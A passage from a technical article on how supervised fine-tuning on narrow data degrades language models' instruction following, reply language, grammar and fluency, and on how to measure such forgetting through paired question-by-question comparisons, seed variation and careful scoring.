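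After the training, the models' median reply to an IFEval prompt shrank from 190 words to 20. One prompt asks for a letter to a friend, all in lowercase, telling them to go and vote. SmolLM3 originally wrote a 155-word letter without capitals, but after the training it wrote "Please go and vote in the upcoming election." The new reply is too short to be a letter, and its capital P breaks the lowercase rule. The training answers averaged about 30 tokens, so the model seems to have learned their length along with their facts. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) describes the same effect in Qwen3-4B, whose average IFEval reply shrank from 1,721 characters to 572 after ordinary SFT.

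The pass rate fell least for requirements about length. It dropped by 11 points, compared with 55 or more for requirements about structure or specific content, such as a set format or a required ending. This is probably because a 20-word reply stays under a 100-word limit but has little room for a title, three sections and a postscript.

LoRA did less damage here than full fine-tuning, but the models also learned less. Their scores on five general tests, including IFEval, fell by an average of 13.7 points with LoRA, compared with 28.1 with full fine-tuning. Their scores on the new knowledge rose by only 5.1 points, compared with 15.2. This fits what Thinking Machines saw with its documents.

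### Nineteen models and their parents

The same thing has happened to widely downloaded models. Tang and colleagues compared 19 fine-tuned models with the assistant models they were built from. They downloaded eight mathematics models and eight programming models from Hugging Face, and trained three nutrition models themselves on 40,000 meal descriptions. They report strict, prompt-level accuracy, the harshest of IFEval's four scoring methods.

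| | Parents | Fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| **Mathematics (average of 8 pairs)** | | |
| Correct answers, AIME 2024 | 11.3% | 56.0% |
| IFEval | 71.3% | 52.7% |
| Correct answers, MathIF | 40.6% | 65.0% |
| All requirements met, MathIF | 50.1% | 21.3% |
| **Programming (average of 8 pairs)** | | |
| Problems solved, LiveCodeBench | 20.1% | 55.5% |
| IFEval | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| Exactly three comment lines, as requested | 31.5% | 19.1% |
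| **Nutrition (average of 3 pairs)** | | |
| Average error in the estimates (lower is better) | 35.3 | 16.4 |
| Non-food input recognised | 98.8% | 22.6% |

The mathematics models solved about five times as many problems as their parents did on AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition problems. The two MathIF rows matter most for the trade-off because both describe the same replies. After fine-tuning, the share of problems solved rose by 24 points, and the share of replies that met all the requirements fell by 29 points. Many users need replies that are correct and also meet all the requirements, and at most 21.3% of the fine-tuned models' replies can have done both. If the two were independent, the share of replies that did both would have fallen from about 20% to about 14%.

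In one programming example, the fine-tuned model was more accurate than its parent but followed the instructions less closely. The prompt asked for a program that joins three binary numbers into the largest possible number, with exactly three lines of comments. The parent model wrote the three comment lines, but its program returned 29 for 1, 2 and 3, when the maximum is 30. The fine-tuned model wrote a correct program with no comments.

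Most of the mathematics and programming models had trained on long worked reasoning, so short replies can't explain these losses. Too much text may be the problem instead. Fu and colleagues found that three reasoning models met fewer requirements in replies with longer working. They suspect that a requirement has less influence on the final answer when so much text separates the two. Shi and colleagues' results are compatible with this. Failures in their experiments were rarest when a reply was within 25% of the length of the parent's, and far more common when it was much shorter or much longer.

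These averages are limited evidence, though, because all sixteen mathematics and programming models descend from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, and four of the eight mathematics models have the same parent. The models' makers also used different data and methods, so the comparison can't show which part of the training did the harm. In a more controlled test, Fu and colleagues fine-tuned the raw Qwen2.5-7B on 18,000 worked solutions from a larger model. Its average score on mathematics tests rose from 13.6% to 23.1%, but its hard accuracy on MathIF, which was already low, fell by about half, from 16.0% to 7.9%.

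### A capital R and a greeting

Some failures are harder to classify. In one MathIF problem, the model must find the remainder of a long polynomial after division by x² − 1 and reply entirely in lowercase. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct kept to lowercase but made an arithmetic mistake and answered −8x + 3. OpenThinker2-32B, which was fine-tuned from it, found the correct remainder, −13x + 3, but used capitals in the name R(x) and at the start of its sentences.

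This reply fails because its prose contains capitals. It would still have failed if R had been the only one, though the failure would be trivial for most users. A mathematician might object that R is a symbol and the rule was meant for words, but the prompt allows no capital letters at all, and the model could have written r(x), as the parent did, without changing the mathematics. A failed check is weaker evidence when the capitals carry meaning. In chemistry, Co is cobalt and CO is carbon monoxide, and a reply in lowercase can't distinguish their symbols. We learn little about the model from a failure there, because the requirement itself makes it harder to answer correctly.

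The nutrition model gave "Hello, world!" a carbohydrate value. Tang and colleagues describe the lost ability as language understanding in one place and as instruction following in another. The prompt supports the second description, because it includes instructions to identify any input unrelated to food as irrelevant, invent no meal, and set all four numbers to 0. A correct reply would therefore give a carbohydrate value of zero. A model that invents a meal breaks an explicit instruction, whether or not it has understood that a greeting isn't food. If the prompt had contained only a request for an estimate, the same reply would be unhelpful but would break no stated requirement.

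To count such failures, Tang and colleagues put IFEval prompts in place of the meal description and searched the replies for phrases such as "contributes about", which signal an invented estimate. This search probably misjudges some replies, but hardly enough to explain a fall from 98.8% to 22.6%, or from 99.6% to 10.7% in Qwen3-8B, the worst case. The training prompts contained the same rule about non-food input. But all 40,000 training inputs described meals, so the rule never applied, and a model could ignore it without increasing its loss.

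## How grammar, fluency and the choice of language suffer

The nutrition prompt also told the model to write its explanation in the language of the meal description if that wasn't English. All 40,000 training descriptions were in English, so a model could ignore this rule too without increasing its loss. Tang and colleagues tested the three models on 2,018 descriptions in other languages and found that fine-tuning reduced the share of replies in the user's language from 77.3% to 1.9%, although it improved the estimates for the same meals.

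A fine-tuned model can reply in the wrong language, which is the easiest language failure to notice. It can also switch languages partway through a reply, make grammatical mistakes, or write grammatically correct sentences that sound foreign to a native reader. The table shows each failure in an invented reply to the mechanic in Hamburg, who asked in German which grease the bearing takes.

| Failure | Example | Usual measure |
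|---|---|---|
| Wrong language | "Use lithium grease." | A program identifies the language of the whole reply |
| Switch partway through | "Verwenden Sie Lithiumfett, because it resists water." | A program checks each line or word |
| Ungrammatical sentence | "Verwenden Sie den Lithiumfett." (The article should be "das".) | Pairs of right and wrong sentences, or a judge |
| Grammatical but unnatural | "Am Ende des Tages ist Lithiumfett die beste Wahl." (A literal copy of the English idiom "at the end of the day".) | Native readers |

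### Detecting the wrong language

For the first two failures, researchers mostly use a language identifier, a small program that guesses the language of a text, often fastText. *Language-Aware Token Boosting* (2026), a study of models that drift into other languages, applies fastText to the whole reply and to each line. For single tokens, it looks up the characters in Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number and distinguishes Greek, Korean and Latin letters.

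All of these checks miss some errors. One English sentence in a long German reply won't change the label of the whole reply, though a line-by-line check will catch it if it is on its own line. The character check finds a single word in Latin letters in a Greek reply, but it can't distinguish German from English, which use nearly the same letters. The mixed sentence in the second row of the table could pass all three checks.

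Checking the language of each line can produce two very different scores. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (Nie, Schmid and Schütze, 2025) reports both the share of replies in which every line is in the right language and the share of all lines that are in the right language. A ten-line reply with one line in the wrong language fails the first test, but nine of its lines count as correct in the second.

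Strong models that nobody has fine-tuned for a narrow domain also produce stray characters from another script. On a translation test, *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) found misplaced Latin letters in 5.07% of replies from Qwen3-235B-Instruct and 0.67% of those from GPT-5-Chat. A developer therefore needs to know the parent model's rate before blaming the fine-tuning. The test prompts should also exclude requests, such as translation, where a second language is correct. *TLPO* (2026), which trains models to avoid language confusion, filters out such prompts by dropping any that contain characters foreign to the target language.

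### After training on English only

Much of what the nutrition models learned from meal descriptions in English carried over to other languages, even though the models had almost stopped replying in those languages. Their average error fell by 30% on the non-English descriptions, from 85.6 to 59.6, and by 54% on the English test.

The 1.9% language figure is more reliable than the 77.3%. Tang and colleagues identified English replies by searching for phrases such as "contribute about", which the prompt had suggested as a pattern for the explanation. They didn't use a language identifier. A reply containing such a phrase is almost certainly in English, at least in part, but the search would miss English replies that were worded differently. So the parent models may have used the right language less than 77.3% of the time, which would make the real fall somewhat smaller.

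The eight mathematics models, most of which had trained on long English solutions, showed a similar loss on MGSM, a set of school problems in ten languages. A reply passed if it contained the word for "answer" in the language of the problem. The parent models passed in 90.6% of replies and the fine-tuned models in 50.2%. This is weak evidence about language, because a model that solves the problem in German but gives the result in its own format, without the word "Antwort", also fails.

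Fine-tuning on even a small amount of English can affect which language a model replies in. In *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025) took a model trained extensively on Norwegian text and fine-tuned it for one pass over 1,000 English conversations. Afterwards, it was more likely to reply to Norwegian prompts in English.

The Swedish-trained model described earlier answered English questions in Swedish, so the cause isn't specific to English. Training on several languages at once doesn't have to cause the problem either. *CC-Tuning* (2025) compares several methods of multilingual SFT, and only one often produced replies in the wrong language. That method's training data often paired a question in one language with an answer in another.

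### When translation training does harm

Translation is a useful test case because every request names the language of the reply. Liu and Niehues (2025), in *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation*, fine-tuned five models with 0.2 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on translation directions missing from the training data. Their smaller training set had 117,000 sentence pairs, each with English on one side and Czech, German, Icelandic, Russian or Chinese on the other. During fine-tuning, the models therefore saw German and Czech but no translations between the two, and they saw no Hebrew, Japanese or Ukrainian.

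In Llama-3-8B, the languages that were missing altogether were not the worst affected. The table gives the share of translations in the right language and a quality score from COMET, a program that predicts how people would rate a translation.

| Llama-3-8B | Before | After, with English instructions | After, with instructions in the target language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained directions, quality | 76.9 | 81.4 | 81.7 |
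| Trained languages in a new combination, right language | 85.1% | 22.1% | 82.0% |
| Trained languages in a new combination, quality | 63.8 | 57.2 | 70.9 |
| Into a language missing from training, right language | 93.5% | 94.1% | 95.1% |
| Into a language missing from training, quality | 71.8 | 79.6 | 80.3 |

Liu and Niehues attribute the collapse in the second row to an accidental pattern in the training data. German input always came with English output, so the model could learn to answer German with English and ignore the language named in the instruction. Nothing in the training data penalised this, just as nothing penalised the nutrition models for ignoring their language rule. Hebrew had no such association with English, so translation from Hebrew did not lose accuracy.

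The last column supports this explanation. When the instructions for translating into Czech were also in Czech, the model had a second cue to the right language, and most of the loss disappeared. But the pattern in the data can't fully explain the loss, because on this training set only Llama-3-8B had the problem and the Qwen models lost little.

The damage spread when the models were trained on a much larger set, which had 54 million sentence pairs joining English with Javanese, Malay and Tagalog and left out Indonesian. In some directions, the models built only for translation fell close to zero on BLEU, which counts the word sequences a translation shares with a reference. To rule out differences in data quality between the two sets as the cause, Liu and Niehues also trained on samples of the larger one. Translation quality changed little with 12,000 sentences per language pair, began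 to fall at 120,000, especially for translation into Indonesian, and was severely damaged at 1.2 million.

A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters forgot much less than one with 0.5 billion, and the larger of the two translation models also forgot less than the smaller. Liu and Niehues conclude that the size of the model relative to the amount of fine-tuning data largely determines how much it forgets. A developer can therefore expect less forgetting with a larger model or less fine-tuning data, but the experiments don't establish a safe ratio and included no model above 8 billion parameters.

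Their second conclusion is that a model's ability to follow instructions protects its language abilities. The evidence comes from two copies of one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They trained the first with requests in plain words ("Translate the given sentence from …") and the second with short language codes in front of the sentences. On translation into Indonesian, the model averaged 64.0 on COMET before training. After training, the first copy averaged 65.3 and the second 60.9. Both copies got worse on BLEU, falling from 8.0 to 6.8 and 5.2 respectively.

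This result supports a narrower conclusion, that it is better to name the language in words the model already understands. The code for Indonesian never appeared in the fine-tuning data, so the second copy could not learn how it worked, whereas any model trained on web text has learned the word "Indonesian". The result is weaker evidence on whether a model that is better at following instructions in general would also keep its languages better.

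When Liu and Niehues trained Qwen2.5-7B both ways, LoRA caused about as much forgetting as full fine-tuning. Earlier work on programming and mathematics had found that LoRA causes less forgetting, and Shi and colleagues found the same with new factual knowledge. Liu and Niehues suspect that the task explains the difference, because their models could already translate and didn't have to change much. They also attached LoRA to many parts of the network, since attaching it to fewer had given worse translations.

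### Where the network chooses the language

A language model computes each token in a series of layers, and Nie and colleagues studied where in this series the choice of language goes wrong. They used Llama3-8B, an assistant with very little training in conversations outside English. Only 19% of its replies to German prompts were in German on every line. The average across 15 languages, including English, was 36.5%, compared with 96.8% for a version trained further on multilingual conversations.

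They first took the token where a reply switches to the wrong language, replaced only that token with the one the multilingual version chose, and let the original model continue. The share of fully correct replies rose from 36.5% to 68.9%. A model's earlier words influence what it writes next, so one word in the wrong language can cause the rest of the reply to follow in that language.

Next they used a tool called TunedLens, which estimates what the model would write if it stopped at a given layer. They applied it to prompts in Arabic, Portuguese, Turkish and Chinese. In the early and middle layers, most of the ten most likely tokens were English, even when the final reply was correct. In the last few layers, tokens in the user's language overtook the English ones in correct replies, but not in failed ones. The counts are rough because many tokens are fragments that several languages share,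 which makes their language hard to identify, but the contrast between correct and failed replies is clear.

A final experiment tested whether particular parts of those last layers cause the failures. Each layer of Llama3-8B has 14,336 units called neurons. Nie and colleagues looked for neurons that contributed much more to the wrong word in Llama3-8B than in the multilingual version, and set the output of the top 100 to zero. The share of lines in the right language rose from 35.7% to 77.8%, averaged over 14 languages. When they instead chose the 100 neurons that were most often important for the wrong word, nothing improved. The first edit worked much better in Portuguese (97%) than in Korean (40%), and it lowered the model's score on a multilingual reasoning test by 1.5 points.

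In this model, the late layers strongly influence the output language. But the study covers only one English-centred model and didn't compare it before and after training on a narrow domain. The nutrition models may also fail in their late layers, but nobody has yet examined their internals.

### Grammar

Language identifiers ignore grammar, so the mechanic's "den Lithiumfett" would count as good German. Linguists test grammar with minimal pairs, pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". A program computes the probability the model assigns to each sentence, so the model doesn't have to write anything. The model passes if it assigns the correct sentence a higher probability.

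Beauchemin, Veilleux and colleagues (2025), in *QFrBLiMP*, built 1,761 such pairs for Quebec French from an official language website. Twelve native speakers also chose between the sentences, so that models could be compared with people. The score for a sentence is its perplexity:

perplexity = exp(L)

Here exp is the exponential function and L is the SFT loss over every token of the sentence. A loss of 1.073, as in the grease example, gives a perplexity of about 2.9. The model assigns a higher average probability per token to the sentence with the lower perplexity.

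Beauchemin and colleagues compared 77 models, including Llama-3.1-70B before and after Meta trained it to follow instructions. They report that the model's accuracy on French sentence pairs that test ordinary negation fell from 96.49% to 85.09% after this training. They suggest that training for conversation may have overwritten some knowledge of formal grammar, or that the drop may come from a mismatch between instruction training in English and a test in French.

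The second explanation looks doubtful for this model. Nie and colleagues describe the smaller Llama3.1-8B as optimised for multilingual use, and it almost always replied in the right language, so the instruction training in this family probably included languages other than English. The size of the drop is also doubtful. Beauchemin and colleagues' full results show a smaller drop between the same two models on the same pairs, from 94.74% to 89.47%. On the 114 negation pairs, that is six more mistakes rather than 13.

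The other 19 kinds of grammar don't suggest a general decline. In the same results, the instruction-tuned model scored lower on ten of the 20 kinds, the same on two and higher on eight, including the negation of infinitives, where it scored four points higher. Its average was only about half a point lower.

*MultiBLiMP 1.0* (2025), a collection of minimal pairs in many languages, notes that researchers still disagree about whether sentence probabilities are a fair test of an assistant. An assistant has learned to write replies in a conversation, so the probability it gives to a bare sentence may be a poor measure of the grammar of those replies. One alternative is to ask the assistant which sentence is correct, but someone still has to read what the pump company's model writes to find out whether it gets its articles wrong.

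### Text that reads like a translation

Text can follow every rule of grammar and still sound foreign. This is called translationese because it's common in translations, including professional ones. Fine-tuning can directly teach a model to write this way. Most smaller languages have no large collection of instructions and answers by native writers, so developers often translate an English collection by machine and train on the result.

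Samuel and colleagues measured how this affects a model's Norwegian. Starting from the same model, they trained one version by SFT on machine-translated answers and another by reinforcement learning on its own answers to the same prompts. A separate language model scored those answers. Five native speakers then compared the two versions' replies to 100 prompts and were asked only which was more fluent.

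The version that had learned from its own answers won 67.5% of the comparisons, counting ties as half a win. It won roughly 51% outright and lost roughly 16%, and about a third were ties. The readers found both versions fluent, and the version trained on translated answers showed only occasional traces of translationese. That version beat Mistral Nemo, a general multilingual assistant, in 87.5% of comparisons. So training on translated answers did some harm, but far less than using an assistant with little Norwegian.

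The two versions differ in training method as well as in text, so this comparison alone can't prove that the translations were to blame. For stronger evidence, Samuel and colleagues kept the training method the same and changed only the program that translated the answers. To score many models cheaply, they trained a program to judge fluency. It agreed with the readers' shared verdict in 85.5% of clear cases, slightly more often than the individual readers did. The fine-tuned model scored 85.7 out of 100 with the best translations and 68.2 with those from a small, older system.

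Even one pass over examples translated into Norwegian before the reinforcement learning led to a lower final score (91.0) than one pass over English examples (94.2). The difference is small, but the English examples did less harm to the model's Norwegian than the Norwegian ones did. Samuel and colleagues also cite a study by Kunz that found a rapid loss of fluency after training on machine-translated Swedish.

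Studies of translation disagree about whether SFT makes text more literal. *Lost in Literalism* (2025) traces unnatural translations to supervised training on examples that were themselves unnatural, and reduces the problem by polishing the examples and removing the worst. In *The Fine-Tuning Paradox*, Stap, Hasler and colleagues (2024) found that LLaMA and Falcon models translated less literally after fine-tuning on texts paired with their translations, but became worse at adjusting formality on request and at translating whole documents. Different training data could explain the disagreement, since the better the translations a model learns to copy, the less literal its own should be.

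Good translations may not exist for the smallest languages. *LLMs for Extremely Low-Resource Finno-Ugric Languages* (2024) reports human ratings of machine-translated instructions in languages such as Võro and Livonian, and concludes that machine translation can work in some cases but is "far from ideal". Developers working in these languages may have to choose between somewhat unnatural training text and none at all.

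### Better Greek, and a model that wouldn't switch

Fine-tuning can also improve a model's grammar. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) used LoRA and about 118,000 examples to train four models from Alibaba, OpenAI and Nvidia to reason in Greek. Another language model then judged whether the models' Greek was grammatical.

| Model | Judged grammatical before | After |
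|---|---|---|
| NemotronH (Nvidia) | 13 of 58 | 27 of 57 |
| Nemotron-3.5 (Nvidia) | 12 of 58 | 29 of 58 |
| Gpt-OSS (OpenAI) | 32 of 57 | 40 of 58 |
| Qwen3.6 (Alibaba) | 41 of 58 | 42 of 58 |

All four models' scores rose. The two Nvidia models' scores more than doubled, which is hard to explain by chance. With so few items, the gain in Gpt-OSS could be chance, and Qwen gained only one correct answer. The judge's scores were also easily distorted. Gpt-OSS first appeared to have got worse because a software fault had put a stray marker in front of correct answers. Its score showed a gain once Kirouane and Petrocheilos removed the marker.

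These models were trained mostly on Greek and tested in Greek, so better grammar was one aim of the training. The result shows that SFT with LoRA doesn't have to harm grammar in the language of the training data. The pump company's situation is different because it trains on English and finds damage in German.

The kind of data probably helped. Kirouane and Petrocheilos translated the questions for the reasoning examples, but for most of them a commercial model wrote a new solution directly in Greek. They kept only solutions with correct final answers. The fine-tuned models may still have picked up a machine's style of Greek. On mathematics problems, the original Qwen model scored 95.6% on questions translated by people and 90.7% on questions translated by a model from the same family as that commercial model. All three fine-tuned versions tested this way scored slightly higher on the machine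 translations. No native readers compared the models' Greek, so the study doesn't show whether it also became more natural.

The training changed the language of reasoning much more than the grammar. The original models never wrote their reasoning in Greek, even for Greek questions, but after training about 98% of their reasoning on such questions was in Greek. Fine-tuning also stopped the Qwen model from switching languages, which it had done 16.4 times per 100 sentences. Unlike accuracy, the share of Greek hardly changed when Kirouane and Petrocheilos repeated the training with other random seeds.

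An earlier version of the training, which taught the models to reason in Greek without any matching English examples, left Qwen unable to switch its reasoning language on request. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos gave this version of Qwen 1,000 Greek questions and told it to reason in English, it never did, whereas the original model always did. It could still reason in English, and did so for 99.3% of English questions.

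They then retrained the models on pairs of the same problem and solution in Greek and English. Qwen now obeyed the instruction to reason in English on 44.8% of Greek questions, and Gpt-OSS on 62.5%. Neither Nvidia model ever obeyed it. When told to reason in Greek on English questions, all four models did so about 84 to 93% of the time.

Only Qwen partially recovered, although Kirouane and Petrocheilos describe this as a partial recovery on two models. Gpt-OSS had still changed language on request about 95% of the time after the earlier, Greek-only training, so if the two figures are comparable, the paired examples made it worse at this. The same training data can evidently leave one model stuck in one language and another able to switch, and Kirouane and Petrocheilos say they can't yet explain why.

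## How to measure the gain and the damage

Suppose the pump company also tests its model on 1,000 general-knowledge questions with four options each. The parent gets 700 right and the fine-tuned model gets 680. The damage may be larger than this fall of two percentage points suggests, because the score is the same whether the model lost 20 correct answers and gained none or lost 200 and gained 180.

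An average over several tests can hide damage. The eight mathematics models that Tang and colleagues studied gained about 45 points on competition problems and lost about 19 on IFEval. The average of the two scores rose by about 13 points, so a developer who looked only at the average would miss the drop in instruction following.

### Comparing the same questions

The remedy is to save every answer from both models and compare them question by question. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, argue for this because facts can't stand in for one another. A user who asks about one US president gets no help from a model that has forgotten him and learned about another. For the pump company's 1,000 questions, the comparison might look like this:

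| | Fine-tuned model right | Fine-tuned model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent right | 590 | 110 | 700 |
| Parent wrong | 90 | 210 | 300 |
| Total | 680 | 320 | 1,000 |

Harmon and colleagues count the 110 answers that went from right to wrong as forgetting and the 90 that went from wrong to right as backward transfer, an older term for the effect of new training on old tasks. The net loss of 20 could easily be chance. If each of the 200 changed answers had been equally likely to go either way, the two counts would typically differ by about 14, the square root of 200. The overall score reflects only the net loss, so it doesn't show how many answers changed.

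### Taking out the lucky guesses

Some of those changes are due to chance, because a model that picks at random among four options is right a quarter of the time. To correct for this, Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either can answer a question correctly or picks an option at random. For every three wrong answers, they would then expect one answer to be right by chance. The parent got 300 questions wrong, so about 100 of its 700 right answers were probably chance and the other 600 were not.

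Let a be the parent's share of right answers, b the fine-tuned model's share, and k the number of options:

forgetting expected by chance = (1 − a) / (k − 1) × (1 − b)

adjusted forgetting = observed forgetting − forgetting expected by chance (or 0, if that is negative)

most the model could have forgotten = (k × a − 1) / (k − 1)

With these numbers, chance accounts for 0.3 / 3 × 0.32 = 0.032, or 32 questions. Adjusted forgetting is 110 − 32 = 78 questions, which is 13% of the 600 the parent really knew. The expected number of lucky gains is also 32, so the adjusted gain is 58. (The paper's own illustration contains a slip. It puts adjusted forgetting at about 6% when accuracy falls from 80% to 70% and observed forgetting is 10%, but the formula gives 8%.)

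The correction is probably too small. It assumes that the fine-tuned model is no more likely to miss the questions the parent guessed on than any others, but the parent mostly guesses on hard questions. Suppose an unchanged model knows 600 answers and guesses afresh on the other 400 each time. It guesses 100 right on the first attempt and misses 75 of those on the second. The correction subtracts only 30 of these changes, so the other 45 would count as forgotten. A safer baseline is the number of answers that change between two runs of the parent with different random samples.

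### Where in training the losses appear

Harmon and colleagues applied their measure of forgetting to nearly 30 pairs of models, each pair being a model before and after a stage of training, on about 100 sub-tests. They call forgetting low if it is below 10%, moderate if it is from 10% to 20%, and high if it is more than 20%.

| Training | Forgetting | Gains on general tests |
|---|---|---|
| Document training on code or mathematics | Low to moderate, worse for mathematics | Small |
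| Instruction tuning | Low to moderate, worst for culture and factual knowledge | Moderate, mainly in mathematics |
| Reasoning training of a raw model | Mostly low, but moderate for factual knowledge and high for culture | Large in mathematics and logic |
| Reasoning training of an assistant, little data | Low | Small, except on mathematics problems |
| Reasoning training of an assistant, much data | Varies widely | Varies widely |

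Larger models usually forgot less. Forgetting was milder than much of the earlier literature would suggest, which is good news for developers who use broad data. But the pump company is closer to the bottom row, because it trains a finished assistant on narrow data. In that group, the OpenThinker models, trained on a mix of subjects, showed low to moderate forgetting, while the OpenCodeReasoner models, trained on programming, showed high forgetting and few gains. Harmon and colleagues suspect that the breadth of the data explains the difference, but they found no single factor that accounted for all the results.

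The researchers also read individual replies and found that much of the apparent forgetting had other causes. Some of the programming models answered with a number when the prompt asked for the letter of an option, or put the answer inside Python code. To limit this problem, the researchers had another language model extract the answers. The document-trained models appeared to forget a great deal when given a plain chat prompt, but much less when the prompt included worked examples.

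### Training the same model three times

A paired comparison applies to two particular models, and a second training run on the same data would produce a slightly different one. To measure how different, Kirouane and Petrocheilos, who taught models to reason in Greek, trained Qwen three times with the same data and settings, changing only the random seed. The seed determines the starting values of one of LoRA's two matrices and the order of the training examples.

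| Seed | Average score | Logic score | Requested answer line missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

Kirouane and Petrocheilos had been comparing single runs of different recipes and explaining the differences. They then found that the best and worst runs of the same recipe differed by 7.7 points, more than any difference they had explained, and they withdrew or corrected five conclusions. They couldn't have caught the problem from the usual margin of error for a test of this size, about 3.4 points either way, because it covers only the choice of questions, not variation in training.

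The last column matters most for measuring damage, because each prompt asked for the answer on a final line in a set form, and a missing line is a failure to follow instructions. A developer would report severe damage after training only with seed 43, but almost none with seed 44. Other behaviour varied much less between seeds. The median length of the reasoning, for instance, ranged only from 132 to 152 words.

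The number of training runs needed to detect a difference between two recipes is roughly:

n = 2 × ( (1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ )²

Here n is the number of runs for each recipe, σ is the standard deviation between runs of the same recipe, and Δ is the difference to detect. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 1.28 gives a 90% chance of noticing a real difference. The three runs have a standard deviation of 4.4 points, and the largest difference Kirouane and Petrocheilos had seen between single runs was 6.3:

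(1.96 + 1.28) × 4.4 / 6.3 = 2.26, and 2 × 2.26² = 10.2

Detecting the 6.3-point difference would take 11 runs for each recipe, or 22 in all. Detecting a difference of 3.2 points would take about 40 for each. They didn't have the budget for either. These estimates rely on a standard deviation that is a rough guess, since three runs are compatible with any true value from 2.3 to 27.7. Across that range, the number of runs needed to detect the 6.3-point difference goes from 3 for each recipe to about 400.

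One effect on accuracy held up across 15 pooled runs from the whole project. Six models trained only on reasoning examples averaged 73.6, and nine that were then also trained on ordinary conversations averaged 66.7. A split this lopsided would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand. But the training data also changed over the project, and in a comparison limited to runs that used the same version of the data, the probability rose to one in eight.

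### When the scoring goes wrong

Before a program can mark a reply, it has to find the answer in it. Kirouane and Petrocheilos's first scoring program took the last option mentioned in the reply as the answer. If a model gave its answer and then explained why the other options were wrong, the program marked one of those options instead. On one test, this mistake alone gave the fine-tuned model a false lead of 29.8 points. The corrected program reads the final line that the model was asked to write, and searches the rest of the reply only if that line is missing.

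A missing line can still look like lost knowledge. On Greek questions, the released Qwen model left the line out of 18% of its mathematics answers, 23% of its commonsense answers and 46% of its logic answers. Its parent did so in 3% or fewer. Much of the gap between their scores disappears among the replies that contain the line:

| | Parent | Fine-tuned | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, all replies | 92.9 | 83.3 | −9.6 |
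| Mathematics, replies with the line | 96.0 | 95.8 | −0.2 |
| Commonsense, all replies | 82.4 | 75.8 | −6.6 |
| Commonsense, replies with the line | 82.8 | 78.8 | −4.0 |
| Logic, all replies | 42.6 | 37.3 | −5.3 |
| Logic, replies with the line | 42.7 | 39.5 | −3.2 |

This comparison may overstate the fine-tuned model's performance. It drops many more of that model's replies than of the parent's, and if the model tends to leave out the line on hard problems, the remaining questions are easier. It's better to ask the same questions again in another form. In an earlier comparison, all 12 fine-tuned versions scored below the parent on commonsense questions, by 3.0 points. When the prompt asked for only a letter, the fine-tuned model scored 1.7 points higher than the parent. The letter-only form doesn't suit every test, though. On logic questions it lowered the parent's score to 29.6%, below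 the 33% expected from guessing.

Scoring each reply twice separates a loss of knowledge from a loss of instruction following. A strict score accepts a correct answer only in the requested form, and a lenient score accepts it anywhere in the reply. Suppose the parent model scores 80% strict and 82% lenient, and the fine-tuned model scores 60% and 81%. The fine-tuned model has kept its knowledge but lost much of its ability to answer in the requested form. If a pump company's ordering software reads only the final line of each reply, the strict score is the relevant one.

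Prompt templates cause errors that are harder to notice. Chat models expect each message inside a fixed template, which the software that runs the model usually adds. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos tested a later version of their Qwen model, they also reran the earlier version on the same day. The answer line was missing from only 1.1% of the earlier version's replies, compared with 24% when they had first measured it. A default setting in the template had turned reasoning off. The software raised no error, and they caught the problem only because of the rerun. If they had run only the new version with this setting, the difference would have looked like an effect of training.

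Their scoring program also misread Greek numbers. Greek, like German, uses a full stop to separate thousands and a comma for decimals, so the program read a correct 114.200 as 114.2, and 3,5 as 35. This penalised the model for writing numbers as its users do, though it affected only 5 of 1,100 mathematics answers.

Test questions that also appear in the training data can inflate the gain. In an early version of the Greek logic test, 175 of 450 questions shared a run of 13 words with the training data. Removing them changed individual models' scores by 0.7 to 22.2 points.

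### When readers disagree with the score

A correctly computed score can still mislead if it measures something users don't care about. In *Challenges in Adapting Multilingual LLMs to Low-Resource Languages using LoRA PEFT Tuning*, Khade, Jagdale and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Google's small Gemma models on 52,000 instructions and answers translated into Marathi with Google Translate. Scores fell in 12 of 15 comparisons between a fine-tuned model and its original. The assistant version of Gemma 2 got worse on all five tests, dropping from 0.72 to 0.58 on one test of commonsense reasoning. But when the team compared answers to 150 open questions by hand, they usually judged the fine-tuned models' answers to be better.

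The test scores and the manual comparison can both be right. Khade and colleagues describe such tests as based on the probabilities a model gives to the answer options, so the model may never have to write a sentence of Marathi. The original models sometimes answered in English, which a reader would notice but such a test wouldn't detect. The fine-tuned models may well have become worse at reasoning and better at writing Marathi, which is roughly what the team concluded. However, the manual comparison is fairly weak evidence because the paper doesn't explain who judged the answers or whether they knew which model had written each one.

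Training against a score makes this kind of disagreement more likely. *Qwen3-4B with the AI writing tics trained out* (Kannike, 2026) describes an attempt to make a small assistant write less like a machine. Kannike's program counts habits such as overused dashes and stock phrases, weights them and gives a score per 1,000 words. The original model averaged 121, and human writing usually scores below 15. He had a modified version of the model write answers, kept the ones that scored well, and trained on those.

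| | Original | Intermediate version | Released version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style score (lower is better) | 121 | 9.9 | 12.5 |
| Answers that did what the prompt asked | 78% | 60% | 80% |

The intermediate version had the best style score of the three but wrote badly. Its opinion piece about new sales software contained no opinion, and its article on houseplants cited a study that didn't exist. It also added clauses to the ends of sentences with ", which" or ", so" 28 times as often as the original model had. Kannike traced this to his own instructions to the model that wrote the training answers. He already had checks for damage, including a 30-question quiz and a search for broken text, but he had to add new ones to measure whether an answer served its purpose.

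The style scores of 9.9 and 12.5 don't show which version is better, because the released model itself scored 10.2 in one run and 12.5 in another, a difference Kannike attributes to random sampling. The recovery from 60% to 80% is large, but the same rules that produced those percentages were also used to select the released version's training answers, so some of the improvement may come from learning to satisfy the rules. A blind comparison by readers would be better evidence, but he hasn't run one yet.

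### A short test plan

A developer can guard against most of these errors with a modest amount of work:

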